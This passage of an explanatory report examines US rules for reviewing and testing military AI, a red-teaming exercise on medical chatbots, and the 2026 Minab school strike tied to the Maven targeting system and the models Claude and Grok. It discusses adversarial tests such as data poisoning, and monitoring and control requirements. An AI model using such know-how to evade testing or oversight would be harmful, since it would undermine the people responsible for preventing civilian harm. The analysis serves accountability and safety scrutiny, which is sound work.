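| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that hunts a type of tank | Yes |

The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and any system that is not a weapon. Software that recommends targets can affect who gets killed, but it may avoid senior review if an officer makes the final selection. This gap became more important after a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right.

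### The two reviews

Three officials must approve a weapon before development and again before fielding, which means making it available for real operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
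|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations with the actual controls, training and tactics confirm this |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon in those conditions |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon |
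| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed their review |

In the early review, officials also check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask for instructions. They must consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Finding a problem at this stage costs much less than finding it after years of spending, when there is more pressure to approve the weapon.

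Approval covers the weapon only as the officials reviewed it. The weapon needs a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. A drone approved to hunt tanks in open desert would probably need another review before it could search a city for vans. No numerical threshold defines a substantial change, so someone has to judge whether a software update requires a new review.

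The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need. A provision listed by ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, calls for the defense secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted.

### What human judgment requires

The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment beforehand by choosing the mission, the targets, the area and how long the weapon may operate, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot.

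Suppose a commander checks that there are no civilian lorries in a valley, then sends a drone to destroy missile launchers there. If lorries arrive at random, on average once every five hours, there is a 12% chance that at least one will enter during a 40-minute mission and a 55% chance during a four-hour mission. The longer the drone operates, the less likely it is that the facts behind even a careful decision still hold.

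Operators also need training, clear information about what the weapon is doing, and a clear way to activate and deactivate it. The directive does not specify how much judgment is enough, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the required level of judgment has lacked a clear definition.

Some vagueness is reasonable, because a crew facing incoming rockets has seconds to react and a team planning a raid may have days. But vagueness also makes a weapon hard to reject, since reviewers have no fixed standard to hold it to. The directive is also vague about reliability. It requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and leaves officials to set the thresholds.

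### Testing with real operators

The Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.101, December 2024) sets out the detailed testing procedures for AI-enabled military systems, including those that are not weapons. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued the manual. The director's office judges whether military systems work in realistic conditions and is independent of the teams that develop them.

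Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see. It can't share any examples with the training data, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and allow for faulty inputs. The Tortus tests of AI scribes lacked this safeguard.

The manual also requires an evaluation of the people and the AI together. Testers consider the system's response time, whether operators can predict what it will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. In a hypothetical test, a model wrongly identifies 45 civilian vehicles as military. Operators with plenty of time reject 40 of these, leaving 5 mistakes. When alerts arrive every few seconds, they reject only 20, leaving 25 mistakes, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

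Testing continues after a system enters use. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests, such as an updated model or a new sensor. Testers must help detect data drift, a gradual change in the data the system receives in use. They also support ways to return the system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it performs poorly.

The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) until methods for testing them mature. A weapon that uses either technique must still go through the realistic testing that Directive 3000.09 requires, but testers have no detailed procedure to follow. US bank regulators also left generative AI out of their guidance.

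### Why no test covers everything

Consider a drone that identifies vehicles. Its accuracy might depend on ten factors, such as the light, weather, altitude, terrain and camouflage. If each factor has just five settings, the number of combinations is

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Running all of these tests at one a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. Real conditions vary more than these tests do, and AI models may react to them in ways that are hard to predict.

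The manual mentions combinatorial testing, among other methods, which looks for failures caused by factors acting together. About 40 well-chosen tests would include every pair of settings, such as snow with low light. But each test includes only 120 of the 15,000 possible combinations of three settings, so 40 tests would cover at most 4,800, or about a third. They could easily miss a failure that occurs only with snow, low light and a certain kind of camouflage. Simulations can cover many more cases, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the reliability of their results depends on how well they represent the real world.

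A test result therefore applies to particular conditions. Here are some invented results for the same drone:

| Condition | Tests | Wrong identifications | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Dusk | 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Snow | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 600 | 27 | 4.5% |

The overall error rate of 4.5% depends on how often the testers flew in each condition. For a unit that flies half its missions in snow, 30% on clear days and 20% at dusk, the expected rate is

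0.5 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% + 0.2 × 6% = 11.8%

The table contains no evidence about fog, so a commander who uses the drone in fog is guessing. The manual addresses this by having testers define the full range of conditions in which the system will operate and justify their conclusions across that range. Directive 3000.09 then requires commanders to use weapons in ways consistent with how they were tested.

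Military testers must also plan for an enemy who will try to make the system fail, which hospitals mostly don't have to do. An opponent who learns that snow confuses the drone may paint vehicles white. The manual therefore includes tests of deliberate deception and of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.

### Clinicians look for faults in medical chatbots

For generative AI, the Pentagon has tried red-teaming, in which people look for ways to make a system fail. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office reported on an exercise in military medicine that it ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases.

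The office planned to use the findings to build benchmark datasets for evaluating future products. For example, if a clinician found that a chatbot took a male soldier's chest pain more seriously than a female soldier's, evaluators could turn the case into a swap test, which changes only the soldier's sex. Doctors would agree on the right answer, and every company that wanted to sell a chatbot to the military would have to run the test. The military should keep some cases secret from developers.

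Red-teaming is good at revealing kinds of failure that the organisers hadn't thought of, and clinicians can spot medical errors that a software tester would miss. But the total of 800 findings doesn't show how often the models fail, because 800 would be 2% of 40,000 responses or 20% of 4,000, and several people may have reported the same fault. The participants were also trying to find faults, so their questions were probably harder than those of ordinary users. The benchmarks may be more useful than the total, because the military can run them again on newer models.

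### Fewer testers and faster adoption

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to cut its staff to 46, about half the previous number. The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere, and it expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

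In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that aimed to make new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of public release. The strategy created a board that could waive internal requirements slowing AI projects, and it listed testing and certification among the obstacles. Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Directive 3000.09 and the testing manual are internal rules, but federal law separately requires operational testing of major weapons programmes.

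President Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for faster adoption but requires testing. National security agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, controllable and "steerable", meaning that people can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives. This definition of "steerable" is close to what AI researchers mean by alignment. The memorandum gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review.

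It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is mainly meant to keep systems available in a war, but it should also keep test results valid for longer than they are for banks and hospitals that rent their models.

### The overdue revision

The memorandum is dated 5 June 2026, so the new version of Directive 3000.09 was due by 3 September. The memorandum sets few requirements for the directive's content beyond keeping up with AI's capabilities, respecting the chain of command and following the memorandum's general policy. The defense secretary must then review the directive every year, which CSIS says is its first fixed revision cycle.

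Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends using the update to tighten the directive's definitions, because people often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". Clearer terms would help because a weapon's classification can determine whether it needs senior review.

In a June letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis of the risks to US troops, and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He warned that an accident could lead other countries to restrict US access to bases or airspace. An adversary might try to cause such an accident by manipulating a system that the military had fielded too quickly.

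### Speed and independent testing

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* argues for speed because AI can protect troops and make strikes more precise. Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose ten drones attack a base each month. A defensive system that is ready now would stop six of them, and another six months of work would raise that to eight. Waiting would let through 36 drones that the current system could have stopped, and the better system would need 18 months to make up the difference. If engineers can upgrade the first system after installing it, there is even less reason to wait.

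Pentagon officials make a similar argument about real drones. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). But supervised weapons that defend bases against drones are already exempt from the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, so weakening those reviews would do little to get these weapons into use faster.

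The argument for speed is weaker for a weapon that searches for targets, because a mistake may kill civilians or friendly troops. Speed is also a poor reason to reduce independent testing, since a weapon's managers and manufacturer, like a bank's business units, have reasons to interpret a doubtful result generously. Demand for testers is also likely to grow, because the Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 and bring together the military's scattered drone programmes, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

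Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, tried to combine faster adoption with stronger checks in a bill they introduced on 8 June, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would make it US policy to "maximize" military uses of AI as far as practicable, under continuous human oversight. It would also write the two reviews into law, with several changes:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Coons–Reed bill |
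|---|---|---|
| Timing of first review | Before formal development | Before prototyping or formal development |
| Who decides | Three senior officials at each stage | The under secretary for research, who consults the vice chairman before fielding |
| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| Role of the test office | Sets standards and evaluates the systems it oversees | Must ensure that every covered system works in realistic conditions |

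The three-year limit would force officials to review a weapon again even if nobody had reported a change. Having one main decision-maker would probably be faster, but the policy and acquisition chiefs would lose their power to block a weapon. The bill would also allow a weapon to operate without continuous human monitoring if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

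The bill applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, so it could cover software that recommends targets. However, it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Congress would need to clarify whether targeting software is exempt.

The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of the bill in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it completed on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft would also create a database of failures and near misses, and require weapons to record how they selected targets. The database would be especially useful because rare failures may not appear in any single weapon's tests. But the draft relies on the test office to check these systems while the administration is trying to cut the office's budget. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December.

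### The British rules

The UK's main rules, set out in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), cover AI across the whole department, including logistics or intelligence software that Directive 3000.09 would leave out. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and the riskiest projects need higher-level approval. British military equipment also needs a safety case, the method the NHS uses for health software. The British rules are better suited to targeting software, because scrutiny depends on the risk rather than on whether the system counts as an autonomous weapon. The American directive is more specific about what officials must verify before a weapon enters service. In both countries the defence department approves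 its own systems.

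## The Maven targeting system and the school strike in Minab

The Pentagon's senior reviews for autonomous weapons may not cover software that only recommends targets, such as the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That day a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing about 120 children. Press reports trace the strike to an intelligence record that was years out of date, but people still disagree about how much Maven contributed.

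### From sensor data to a proposed target

Maven brings satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data into one program. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that it cuts the time needed to plan a strike from hours or days to minutes. Press accounts suggest that the work is divided roughly like this:

| Step | What the software does | What people decide |
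|---|---|---|
| Find | Flags possible targets in images and other data | Analysts judge what each site is and record it in a database |
| Choose | Suggests targets and ranks them; language models summarise documents | A senior officer approves each addition to the strike list, and lawyers examine the list |
| Plan | Suggests weapons and works out details such as fuel | Planners accept or change the plan |
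| Approve | Presents the target for approval | Reviewers check it again in the last 24 to 48 hours, and a commander authorises the strike |

Image recognition is useful for finding moving targets, such as a missile launcher that appears on a road without warning. A fixed target, such as a naval base, may stay for years on a list kept by US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Albergotti's sources say the military's AI is mostly designed for unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was probably a fixed target chosen long in advance.

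### What is established

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter, according to Air Force Times. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between them. Just Security adds that the school got three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. It also had its own website.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

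The evidence that a US missile hit the school is strong, although the Pentagon has not published a finding. An official told NPR that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The military opened a formal investigation in March, and the investigating officer submitted a report in April. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, found that Central Command was still holding the report in July, and the Pentagon had not released it by 26 November.

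Cohen's sources also said that commanders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. No report has been published, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials, and several news stories may rely on the same few people.

### What officials have told reporters

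The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used the label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

Senator Kaine (2026), citing public reporting, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that an analyst had raised concerns in 2019, but staff kept revalidating the school as a military target. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst's note was missed and that computer systems did not share information. The analyst had recorded the changes in a tool that was not connected to the official targeting database.

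Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarises a July CNN report that the military also had automatic warnings. The Pentagon was years behind schedule in moving from a 1980s database, which staff update by hand, to a newer one with AI features. Both databases indicated that the information on the Iranian targets needed updating. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency" because they were under pressure to supply targets quickly. Analysts updated moving targets and immediate threats first and did not get to the base beside the school.

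Harici reports that Hegseth's cuts before the war had also reduced Central Command's team of civilian protection specialists from ten to one full-time employee. According to The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found that by the end of the 2025 fiscal year the department had not fully achieved any objective of its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm.

In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found heavy reliance on AI as well as old intelligence and rushed timelines. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, attributes this account to officials familiar with the findings.

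### Whether Maven was at fault

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Early reports gave this claim some support. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists.

Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but he was not speaking for the investigation.

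Palantir could be right that nothing malfunctioned, and the investigators could also be right that staff relied on the software too much. If a database lists a building as military and Maven recommends striking it, the software has worked as designed. It would help to know whether Maven showed the people who approved the target the warnings that the data was out of date. The fault lies mostly with them if they saw the warnings and ignored them, but the software's design contributed if Maven didn't display them.

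### One target every 86 seconds

Dividing a day by 1,000 targets gives

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 = 86.4 seconds per target

This is the average gap between targets, not the time anyone spent reviewing one. If several people each review different targets at once, the average time available is

time per target = number of reviewers working at once × 86.4 seconds

If ten reviewers split the targets, each would have about 14 minutes per target, and with 50 reviewers each would have about 72 minutes. Spreading the reviews over the 48 hours before the strikes would double these times. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets, so the 86-second figure doesn't prove that the review was careless.

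The figure matters more if one person has to approve every target. A senior officer who approved 1,000 targets over five ten-hour days would have three minutes for each, however many analysts had prepared them. An officer can read a summary in three minutes but can hardly question it, which makes automation bias more likely. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time for review and that mistakes will follow.

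Preparing targets in advance allows more time for review, but the information gets older. Suppose that 1% of the sites on a list change their use each year and nobody updates the records. After ten years the share that has changed is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

On a list of 1,000 sites, that is 96 wrong records. The school strike was probably more a case of a wrong record than of a hurried decision on the day, since the mistake had been in the database for about a decade.

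Speed still played a part, because a military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day needs up-to-date records for all of them. Officials reportedly added hundreds of possible targets in the weeks before the war, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. If software makes planning much faster but analysts still verify sites at the old pace, either strikes have to wait or some sites go unverified.

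### How a wrong record passes through an accurate model

Suppose a database labels 1,000 sites as military, but 20 of them are now civilian. A program that reads the labels, ranks the sites and matches them with weapons without error will still have all 20 civilian sites on its list. A test that checked the program's answers against the same database would find no errors, just as a test based on spending would have passed the hospital algorithm that was meant to measure need.

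Better image recognition also may not prevent an error like the one at Minab, where the database had the right location for the building but the wrong label. Air Force Times cites 2024 figures that put Maven's accuracy at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. That gap is a concern when the software has to identify a vehicle.

Adding reviewers helps only if they have different information. If two reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting a wrong record and work from separate sources, both will miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If both rely on the same database entry, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. This may explain how staff could revalidate the school for years.

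Comparing old and new satellite images could have caught the error. Albergotti reports that software for this already existed, but that reviewers normally requested a comparison only when they noticed something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for Minab. A reviewer who saw only a recent image might have no reason to suspect that the building had changed hands.

The comparison would work better if it ran automatically on every fixed target. Suppose it flags 18 of the 20 changed sites and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the other 980. Analysts would have 67 sites to examine. At two hours each, this would take 134 hours, or about one day for 17 people. It would still miss two civilian sites, so analysts would need other checks, such as searching the internet for the address. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

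The military also needs to decide what happens when a record is too old. The databases reportedly gave warnings, but commanders could approve the target anyway, much as clinicians in Kenya could acknowledge a red alert and leave the treatment unchanged. A stricter system would block any fixed target until someone added a recent image and confirmed what the site was. Commanders might need an exception for a launcher that is about to fire, but probably not for a building that has been on file for ten years.

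Before a war, testers could run an exercise in which they add 300 sites that have changed from military to civilian use and count how many reach the final strike list while staff work at wartime speed. If none do, the rule of three would put the likely miss rate below about 1%, at least for similar sites and staff. The exercise would test the database, the software and the reviewers together, which a test of Maven's image recognition does not.

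### Checking after the strike

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that go unchallenged, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up the same mistake. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

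Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told the Senate that the school was the only incident of civilian casualties he was aware of in more than 13,600 strikes, according to a New York Times story carried by the Miami Herald. That would be an extraordinarily low rate, and the story says investigations by human rights groups and journalists contradict it. A low count can also be expected when a military has few people looking for civilian deaths.

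Legal responsibility doesn't depend on whether the error was deliberate. Lawfare argues that US forces may have broken the laws of war if they failed to take necessary precautions, such as keeping lists of protected sites up to date. EconoTimes reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### What Claude did in the system

Maven reportedly included Anthropic's language model, Claude, when the war began. Accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents.

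Even a summary can influence a decision by what it leaves out, as with AI scribes. But the 2019 warning about the school was in a separate tool, so a perfect summary of the main targeting record might not have included it.

In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty about Claude's role shows how little a supplier may learn about the use of its model in secret operations.

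The military used the language model Grok as well as Claude. That month the US government stated in a court brief that it had used Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in operations against Iran (Akram-Boshar, 2026, *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*).

### Who should limit military use

Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in a public dispute when the war began. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down in late February, and the day before the first strikes, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and the company challenged the label in court.

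The Pentagon holds that the law and elected leaders should set the limits. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, and a commander can't plan an operation around a supplier that might object partway through. Trump's June memorandum reflects the same view by barring suppliers from disabling AI without the government's approval.

Anthropic accepts that military decisions belong to the government, but argues that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. It believes current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The company knows more about how its model fails than most of its customers do. "Any lawful purpose" is also a broad standard, because Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

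Both sides have a point, but a supplier's limits are a weak safeguard. The Pentagon can switch to a company with fewer conditions, and a supplier that can't see how the military uses its model can't easily enforce a contract. Limits set by Congress would apply to every supplier and be harder for the Pentagon to change. Until Congress acts, a contract may be the only outside limit on some uses.

Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the Minab strike, which involved no surveillance of Americans and, as far as the evidence shows, no weapon that chose its own target. Human Rights Watch (2026) proposes that militaries never base targeting decisions solely on automated recommendations. That rule might not have helped either, because people had reviewed the target repeatedly. A requirement to confirm the current use of every fixed target before a strike would have addressed the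 reported failure more directly.
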